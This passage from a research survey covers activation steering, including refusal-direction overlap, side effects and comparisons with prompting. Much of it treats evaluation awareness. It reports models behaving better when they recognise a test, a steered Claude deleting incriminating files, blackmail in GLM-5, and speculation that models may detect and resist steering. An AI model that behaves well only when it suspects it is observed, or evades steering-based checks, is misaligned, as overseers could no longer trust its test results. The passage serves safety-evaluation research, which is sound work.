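where $k$ is the model's sensitivity. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly the change per unit of $m$ depends on the cosine, and took the result as a measure of sensitivity. By this formula, their estimate is $k\lVert v\rVert$, which doubles if the vectors are twice as long. From the 7B to the 32B model, it grew by a factor of 1.5 with prompt A and 3.6 with prompt B. The relative length of Wu and colleagues' vectors varied by a factor of about 2.3 among Qwen3 models. Similar variation here could account for the growth with prompt A, but probably not for all of the growth with prompt B.

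If longer vectors were the cause, the effect of steering should also grow somewhat with model size on plain requests. But that growth would be hard to see, because the 14B model gave unsafe answers to only 4% of plain requests without steering. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds of an unsafe answer would raise a 4% rate to 10%, but a 50% rate to 73%. Jailbreak prompts bring the rate closer to 50%, where steering has more effect. The trend could therefore also come from differences in how close each model's unsteered rate is to 50% under a given jailbreak prompt. The tiny effect of steering on the 3B model under prompt A would make sense if that prompt nearly always succeeded, or nearly always failed, without steering.

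Repeating the experiment with normalised strengths and reporting changes in log-odds would help distinguish between these explanations. Layer choice is a less likely cause, since Li and colleagues steered all four Qwen models between 63% and 75% of the way through their layers.

They also report that steering left general ability almost unchanged, but their tests could easily have missed damage. Gemma 7B scored 22% on MMLU with and without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing. Each of the four Qwen models kept the same TriviaQA score, to a tenth of a point, in every condition listed, which would be surprising if the steering had been active during the test.

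### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues traced the changes to the trait vectors' overlap with the refusal direction, which they computed by the method of Arditi and colleagues. Steering made the models safer when a trait's vector pointed partly towards refusal and less safe when it pointed away. With prompt A, cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation between traits in every model except Qwen2.5 3B, where it explained 2%. The overlap also affected how models responded to harmless requests. Qwen models refused many more of these when steered towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, a trait whose vector overlaps with refusal.

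Each of these correlations has only nine points, one for each trait, so Li and colleagues also tested the explanation by removing the refusal component from each steering vector before adding the vector, using the same projection as in ablation. The edited vectors had no overlap with the refusal direction, but in the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, they still produced about 75 to 89% of the original change in unsafe answers.

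Removal can have such a small effect even when the correlation is above 0.9. Suppose each trait's vector contains an amount $a$ of the refusal direction and $2a$ of another direction that also affects refusal, where $a$ varies between traits. The overlap then predicts the change perfectly, because both amounts rise and fall together, but removing the refusal direction leaves the other one in place. Li and colleagues suggest that this other direction could be one of the additional refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Alternatively, later layers could rebuild the refusal component after the edit.

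### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviours that matter in deployed assistants, such as conciseness, empathy, debugging persistence and strictness about refusing, and measured how steering each one affected all the others. They used Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 47 to 52 of the 67, depending on the model, so these could serve as steering targets.

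For each of these, they found the range of strengths that kept the text coherent and generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths in that range. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, the team fitted a line to the scores and multiplied its slope $M_{ij}$ by the width $w_i$ of the range of strengths:

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i\, M_{ij}$$

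This is the change in behaviour $j$ across the usable range of steering for behaviour $i$. The judge is a weakness, because one researcher's blind ratings agreed well with its scores on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

Between 33 and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, and the median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the judge's scale. A single pattern, a trade-off between longer, more elaborate answers and terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects in each model.

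Steering Gemma 3 12B caused about 32 side effects per steered behaviour, compared with 22 for the 4B model. The larger model's text also broke down only under stronger steering, so Ong and colleagues typically steered it about twice as strongly relative to the length of its activations. The stronger steering could therefore explain the difference, and they compare effect sizes only within a model.

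Many side effects were asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18 to 26% of pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs. No measure of similarity between two steering vectors can predict this asymmetry, because the similarity of A to B equals that of B to A.

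The asymmetry can arise because the direction that causes a behaviour differs from the direction that measures it. Suppose that behaviours A and B have steering directions $v_A$ = (1, 0) and $v_B$ = (0, 1), and that the directions $r_A$ = (1, −1) and $r_B$ = (1, 1) measure how strongly a model shows each behaviour. Each steering direction raises its own behaviour by 1. But $v_A \cdot r_B = 1$ and $v_B \cdot r_A = -1$, so steering towards A raises B, while steering towards B lowers A. The steering directions have a cosine similarity of 0, which would not predict either effect.

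Ong and colleagues used this distinction to forecast side effects without steering. They trained a probe for each behaviour on ordinary text, along with a linear map $W$ that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the steered layer. The predicted effect of behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is $(W v_i) \cdot r_j$. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right in 68 to 78% of cases. Cosine similarity got it right in 66 to 75% of cases on its own largest predictions, so the difference could be chance. The forecast was clearly better than cosine similarity at ranking side effects overall, but its rank correlations were only 0.27 to 0.39.

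### Two opposite findings about refusal

Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between overlap with the refusal direction and changes in refusal. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models, and the upper ends of the 95% intervals were only 0.06 to 0.19. They conclude that low overlap with a safety direction is no evidence that a steering vector is safe.

Both teams tested Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement. In that model, Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between overlap and unsafe answers on plain requests, so more overlap went with more refusal. Jailbreak prompts therefore can't explain the disagreement either. The two experiments differ in almost everything else.

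| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steered behaviours | 9 traits | 46 to 51 assistant behaviours |
| Source of the vectors | Answers to multiple-choice questions | Prompts that express or suppress a behaviour |
| Refusal direction | Harmful minus harmless requests, selected for control over refusal | Prompts that express or suppress strict refusal |
| Test prompts | 100 clearly harmful requests | 96 prompts of six kinds, 16 of them borderline harmful |
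| Measure of refusal | Share of unsafe answers | Judge's score for declining, redirecting or adding heavy caveats |
| Strength | Unscaled vectors, same multipliers for all | Fraction of activation length, adjusted for each behaviour |

The prompts and the measure of refusal are probably the main reasons for the disagreement. Five sixths of Ong and colleagues' prompts are requests that a model has little reason to refuse, such as fixing code or writing a scene. A steering vector that makes the model add caveats to those answers would raise the model's refusal score without making it more likely to refuse a harmful request. The refusal directions also come from different contrasts, and only Li and colleagues selected theirs for its effect on harmful requests. Testing Ong and colleagues' Qwen vectors on the harmful requests from JailbreakBench would show how much of the disagreement comes from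 the prompts.

The two studies agree more on the practical question than their main results suggest. Li and colleagues' edited vectors had zero overlap with the refusal direction but still changed how often models gave unsafe answers. A developer who checks only a steering vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction could therefore approve one that weakens a model's safety training.

### Steering compared with prompting

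A developer could also prompt the model to behave differently. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including activation steering, prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The goal was to make the model mention a given concept while it responded to ordinary instructions. The comparison used up to 500 concepts.

They measured side effects with eleven scores, covering fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmless requests, among others. For each score, they divided the loss caused by steering by the score's full range, giving $D_j$, and averaged the results:

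$$\text{composite side effect} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} D_j$$

A value of 0.10 means that the scores got worse by 10% of their range on average.

On both models, any activation method that had a stronger effect than a prompt written by another language model also had larger side effects. The table shows results for four methods on Gemma 2 2B, from a test with English instructions. All three scores run from 0 to 2.

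| Method | Gain in mentioning the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

A-PSR is a trained method that steers at every layer and adjusts its strength at each token to imitate the effect of a prompt. The steered answers mentioned the concept more than prompted answers did, but were less relevant. A-PSR's composite side effect was 0.11 on the 2B model and 0.12 on the 9B model. The difference in means, the usual method in research on refusal and truth, had a weaker effect than the prompt and larger side effects.

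An average of eleven scores depends on how they are weighted, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When all sets of weights were equally likely, prompting kept its position in more than 99.8% of draws. When a few scores had most of the weight, prompting kept its position in 89% of draws for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model.

Side effects also grew when the instructions were in other languages. Steering with the difference in means lowered the 2B model's relevance by an average of 0.61 points in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, compared with 0.27 in English. The prompt lowered it by 0.20 points, compared with 0.11 in English. Tests on familiar prompts can therefore underestimate the side effects of steering in practice.

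The study can't show whether the trade-off improves with size. For methods that act at one layer, Yang and colleagues used layer 20 in both models, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but 48% of the way through the 9B one. Steering towards particular words tends to work best in late layers, so this choice may have made those methods perform worse in the larger model. Making a model bring up an unrelated concept is also a different task from changing whether it refuses or lies, so a method that did badly in this study could still do well at changing refusal or lying.

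### Above 72 billion parameters

The largest model in these six studies, Qwen2.5 72B, is dense, as are the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Researchers have steered larger mixture-of-experts models, including Z.ai's GLM-5 and the 320-billion-parameter model in which Shi and colleagues controlled refusal. The six studies provide little basis for predicting how strongly such models need to be steered. Ali and colleagues' curve is flat at those sizes because of its formula, and Wu and colleagues tested for a trend only in models up to 14 billion parameters.

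Comparing models at equal effect would avoid the need for a common unit of steering strength. A researcher would raise the strength in each model until steering reversed, say, half of its refusals, then compare the side effects. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they plotted side effects against the intended effect instead of strength, and the same plot would work for a model of any size.

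## The evaluation-awareness direction, from small models to GLM-5 and Claude

Evaluation awareness is a model's internal distinction between being tested and being used for real. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Anthropic therefore steers new Claude models as part of its safety testing, to find out whether they behave well only because they recognise the test. This is the main case of steering in frontier systems. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025).

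A model may write that a scenario looks like a test, which is called verbalised awareness. It may also represent the scenario as a test without saying so, in which case researchers have to look for that awareness in its activations.

### Fifteen models and a power law

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear probes can separate test prompts from real-use prompts in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes also classified existing safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that these evaluations already look artificial to the model.

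In 2025, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, extended this work to 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They found that evaluation awareness, as measured by linear probes, follows a power law:

$$E = a N^{b}$$

Here $E$ is the awareness score, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Doubling $N$ multiplies the score by $2^b$.

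If the score has a maximum, the law must fail above some model size. For example, if $E$ is AUROC minus 0.5, so that 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect, and it rises from 0.1 in the smallest model tested to 0.3 in the largest, then $b$ is about 0.2. The law would then predict perfect separation at roughly 900 billion parameters and impossible scores for anything larger, including the largest open models today.

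Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the law can help forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. Such a forecast would also require evidence that models act on the difference between tests and real use, because they can represent that difference without changing their behaviour.

### From format to context

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, September 2026) examines which clues models use to recognise a test. It covers three Gemma 3 models, Llama 3 8B and two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, ranging from 1 to about 14 billion parameters.

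The researchers asked each model whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, and why. Llama 3.3 70B then sorted the explanations into categories, matching human labels 93% of the time. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the stated reasons concerned the prompt's format, such as a multiple-choice layout, or artificial details, such as made-up website names. In Gemma 3 12B and Phi-3 Medium, about 60% of the reasons concerned these clues, and about 35% came from recalling a known benchmark or working out what the prompt was for.

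Stated reasons may not match the computation behind a verdict, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each input token contributed to it. They used integrated gradients, which adds up the effect of a token as its input vector $x_i$ grows from zero to its full value:

$$\text{IG}_i = x_i \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} F(\beta x)\, d\beta$$

$F$ is the model's preference for the answer "Evaluation" over "Deployment". The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total in Phi-3 Mini and 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium, so the larger model's answer depended on more of the prompt.

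Chaudhary and colleagues measured how well a probe separates two kinds of prompt, while Singh and Chaudhary's main finding is about the reasons and tokens behind a model's own verdict. The results are compatible, since larger models may separate the prompts better by detecting format better, understanding context better, or both.

But if larger models use different clues from smaller ones, the power law may combine two different abilities in one score. A trend that starts with models recognising a multiple-choice layout would then be a poor guide to how a large model will treat a realistic scenario without that layout. Researchers could check this by rewriting tests and real conversations in the same format and measuring the trend again.

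Singh and Chaudhary also tried to change the verdicts on 200 prompts that the models had confidently judged to be tests. The table shows how many verdicts changed from test to real use when they steered the models, when they edited the prompts to remove clues, and when they did both.

| Model | Steering | Prompt editing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 46.5% | 66.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.5% | 59.5% | 69.5% |
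| Gemma 3 4B | 15.5% | 56.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.5% | 39.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.0% | 40.5% | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 41.0% | 48.0% | 78.0% |

Steering worked best in the two largest models, but the same nominal strength can push some models harder than others. Before steering, the models judged every prompt to be a test, so any disturbance could only move verdicts towards real use. The table doesn't include a random vector for comparison, so it's unclear how many verdicts an arbitrary push would change.

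### From verdicts to behaviour

Steering test awareness matters more for safety testing if it also changes what a model does. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that such steering can affect how far reasoning models comply with harmful requests.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to write type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector made the model act during tests as if it were deployed. The researchers knew how the model should behave in deployment because they had trained the difference into it, but nobody has such a reference for Claude.

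Prompting can work better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that prints a marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker rate close to zero on every dataset, and steering vectors were less effective. A model more inclined to treat prompts as tests might disregard such a statement, though, and could even take it as a sign of a test.

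### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's report on testing the model, describes steering with 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were features of a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. One, for example, was the activation for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation for "The following is a real scenario".

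Anthropic steered the model away from each vector at every token and counted misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence of the model's own misconduct. The main test used 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios designed to elicit misaligned behavior.

| Test | Unsteered responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
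|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, every vector reduced verbalised awareness, but most raised the rate of misaligned actions to only 1–5% or not at all. As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random features, scaled to the same length as the ten chosen ones. The random features reduced awareness less and caused no misaligned actions. They were a less exact control for the four vectors from prompt pairs, which had different lengths.

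In one scenario, the model could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window. Without steering, it refused, and its answer didn't mention a test. When Anthropic steered it away from the idea of being tested, it deleted the files. Anthropic says this suggests that unverbalised awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also didn't discuss whether to delete the files, so Anthropic adds that the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

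An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on evaluation awareness.

Anthropic also steered the model during 50 automated audits, in which another model set up longer scenarios to bring out bad behaviour. Steering away from the "Fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of bad behaviour more than steering with random features did. In one audit, the steered model kept a mine running at full production after learning that its runoff was poisoning villagers. Most of the new misbehaviour was compliance with harmful instructions, not pursuit of the model's own aims.

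Anthropic thinks evaluation awareness explains part, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour on some tests. The company suspects that recognising a test makes the model more likely to keep its ethical principles in mind, and found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators.

Another explanation is that some vectors affect behaviour directly. The "Fake or suspicious content" feature responds to false statements and raises the probability of words such as "fraud". A model that is worse at noticing fraud may go along with it more often, whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic thinks its vectors are unlikely to mix awareness with ethics, partly because its prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but that argument is weaker for this feature.

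The evidence that these features matter without steering is also weak. Anthropic examined 1,000 unsteered honeypot responses from the earlier version, focusing on those that didn't mention a test. Four of the features, including this one, predicted which of those responses were misaligned only slightly better than chance.

### Later Claude models

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 are harder to attribute to evaluation awareness. Anthropic's system card reports that steering against awareness modestly increased misaligned behaviour in the audits, but steering with random features had similar, weaker effects. Anthropic concludes that some of the change probably came from pushing the activations outside their usual range. In the blackmail test, some of the vectors meant to reduce awareness slightly raised misaligned actions, while the random ones didn't. On tests of sycophancy and compliance with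 a deceptive system prompt, some of the vectors meant to reduce awareness made the model behave better, and random ones sometimes caused changes of similar size.

Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.5 was deliberately underperforming on biology questions. Steering against evaluation awareness or refusal had no significant effect on its scores.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest effect came from a vector that contrasts being tested with having a conversation. According to the system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, steering against this vector raised misaligned behaviour above the unsteered rate of Opus 4.5 but not above that of Sonnet 4.5. Random controls had substantially smaller effects. Most of the increase was in cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts.

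Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes two interpretations from the card. The first is that Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist misuse in real deployment than the tests suggest. The second is that asking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, it would also ask this in real deployment, and the steered behaviour would be misleading.

Anthropic also estimated unverbalised awareness with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Mowshowitz notes that steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned a test but had much less effect on unverbalised awareness. If so, the steered model may still have represented the scenario as a test, and we can't infer from its behaviour how it would act if it believed the situation was real.

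Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, followed a similar pattern. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of its system card, reports more cooperation with misuse but limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic still describes the effects on behaviour as modest. These results don't show whether the effects change with model size, because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' parameter counts.

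### Blackmail and a bookshelf in GLM-5

Outside researchers can steer open models but not Claude. In 2026, the Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on Z.ai's GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters according to Alignment Metrics' *RL-Safety Matrix*. The team used a scenario in which company emails give the model an incentive to commit blackmail. Gala Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* describes the results but doesn't give exact blackmail rates.

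The team steered all layers at once and checked that GLM-5 could still do mathematics and use software tools. Some vectors contrasted evaluation with deployment, as Anthropic's had. Others were controls made from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing or ethics. In one pair, a woman puts a book on the bottom shelf in one sentence and on the top shelf in the other.

The bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none and made the model say much more often that it was being evaluated.

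Effects also didn't always grow with steering strength. One vector reduced verbalised awareness and also reduced misaligned actions among responses that didn't mention a test. If less awareness simply caused more misbehaviour, those actions should have increased.

The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real differences in how models behave when they recognise a test, but says confidence requires more work. The bookshelf result is consistent with that view, because the vector also changed how often GLM-5 mentioned an evaluation and so may have affected blackmail through evaluation awareness. However, the result shows that the meaning of the sentences used to make a vector can't fully explain its effect.

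The team also tried vectors that change what the model thinks a test is for, such as measuring safety or capability. In early results, these were at least as effective as vectors that suppress awareness of the test.

### Choosing a control vector

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes its behaviour. Before crediting a change to a particular direction, researchers need to know how much other vectors of the same size change the behaviour. The choice of control vectors matters because some have much weaker effects than others of the same size.

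A random direction is a weak control. In a small test, Ong and colleagues found that one moved a judge's scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual steering strength, while their behaviour vectors typically had side effects of 0.20 to 0.25 points.

Geometry helps explain the gap. A random vector and a fixed direction in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.011 in the 8,192 dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B. But most of the variation in Ying and colleagues' truth data for that model lay in fewer than 200 dimensions. If the direction that controls a behaviour and the difference between two sentences unrelated to it both lie in the same 200 dimensions, their typical cosine is $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.071. That difference could then affect the behaviour about six times as much as random noise of the same length.

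Anthropic's random features are a stricter control than noise because an autoencoder learns them from real activations. But each feature is a single component, while the difference between two sentences' activations can combine many. This may be one reason unrelated vectors had larger effects in the GLM-5 experiment.

Another possible reason is how close each model was to misbehaving without steering, since the same change in log-odds moves a rate near zero much less than one near 50%. If a control vector adds 2 to the log-odds of a misaligned action, a rate of 0.01% rises to only 0.07%, and a test with 100 prompts would probably find no misaligned actions. The random features may therefore have affected Sonnet 4.5 even though it took no misaligned actions under them.

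Researchers should also look at the spread of the controls' effects and not only the average. If half of them raise blackmail by 30 percentage points and half lower it by 30, the average is zero, but an intended vector that raises blackmail by 25 points is unremarkable. If the intended vector were no different from the controls, it would have the largest effect among itself and $k$ controls with probability

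$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Getting this chance down to 5% takes 19 controls. Someone who tries 14 intended vectors and reports the strongest needs more.

A vector that beats the controls is unusual, but it may not work by changing evaluation awareness. To show that it does, researchers need a separate measure of awareness, such as an activation oracle, and preferably a similar change in behaviour when they make the test itself more realistic.

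Vectors related to testing can also have opposite effects. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector for Qwen3.6 27B that contrasts grading by a script with grading by a person. Steering towards script grading made the model more willing to take violent actions, whereas in Claude, steering away from evaluation awareness increased bad behaviour. "Being tested" may therefore not be a single property with a single effect.

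### Models that notice steering

Steering against evaluation awareness works best if the model doesn't detect the steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can teach models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect when someone has added a vector to their activations and to name the concept it represents.

Its controls test whether the models detect the vector or just guess from the text. In one, the researchers added random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, and the correct answer was that no concept was present. In another, the prompt named the wrong concept. When the system prompt directed the conversation towards a different topic, detection was 70% at a steering strength of 2 and 84% at 16.

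Researchers trained these models to notice steering, though Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 have also detected added concepts in some experiments. A model that notices steering has good evidence that it is in an experiment, and Anthropic's steering is meant to suppress that belief. Stronger steering might therefore suppress the evaluation-awareness direction while giving the model a new reason to suspect a test.

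*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that models will increasingly recognise steering and resist it, and reports that larger models have a narrower range of useful steering strengths. The evidence on that range is mixed, since Ong and colleagues could steer Gemma 3 12B more strongly than Gemma 3 4B before the text broke down.
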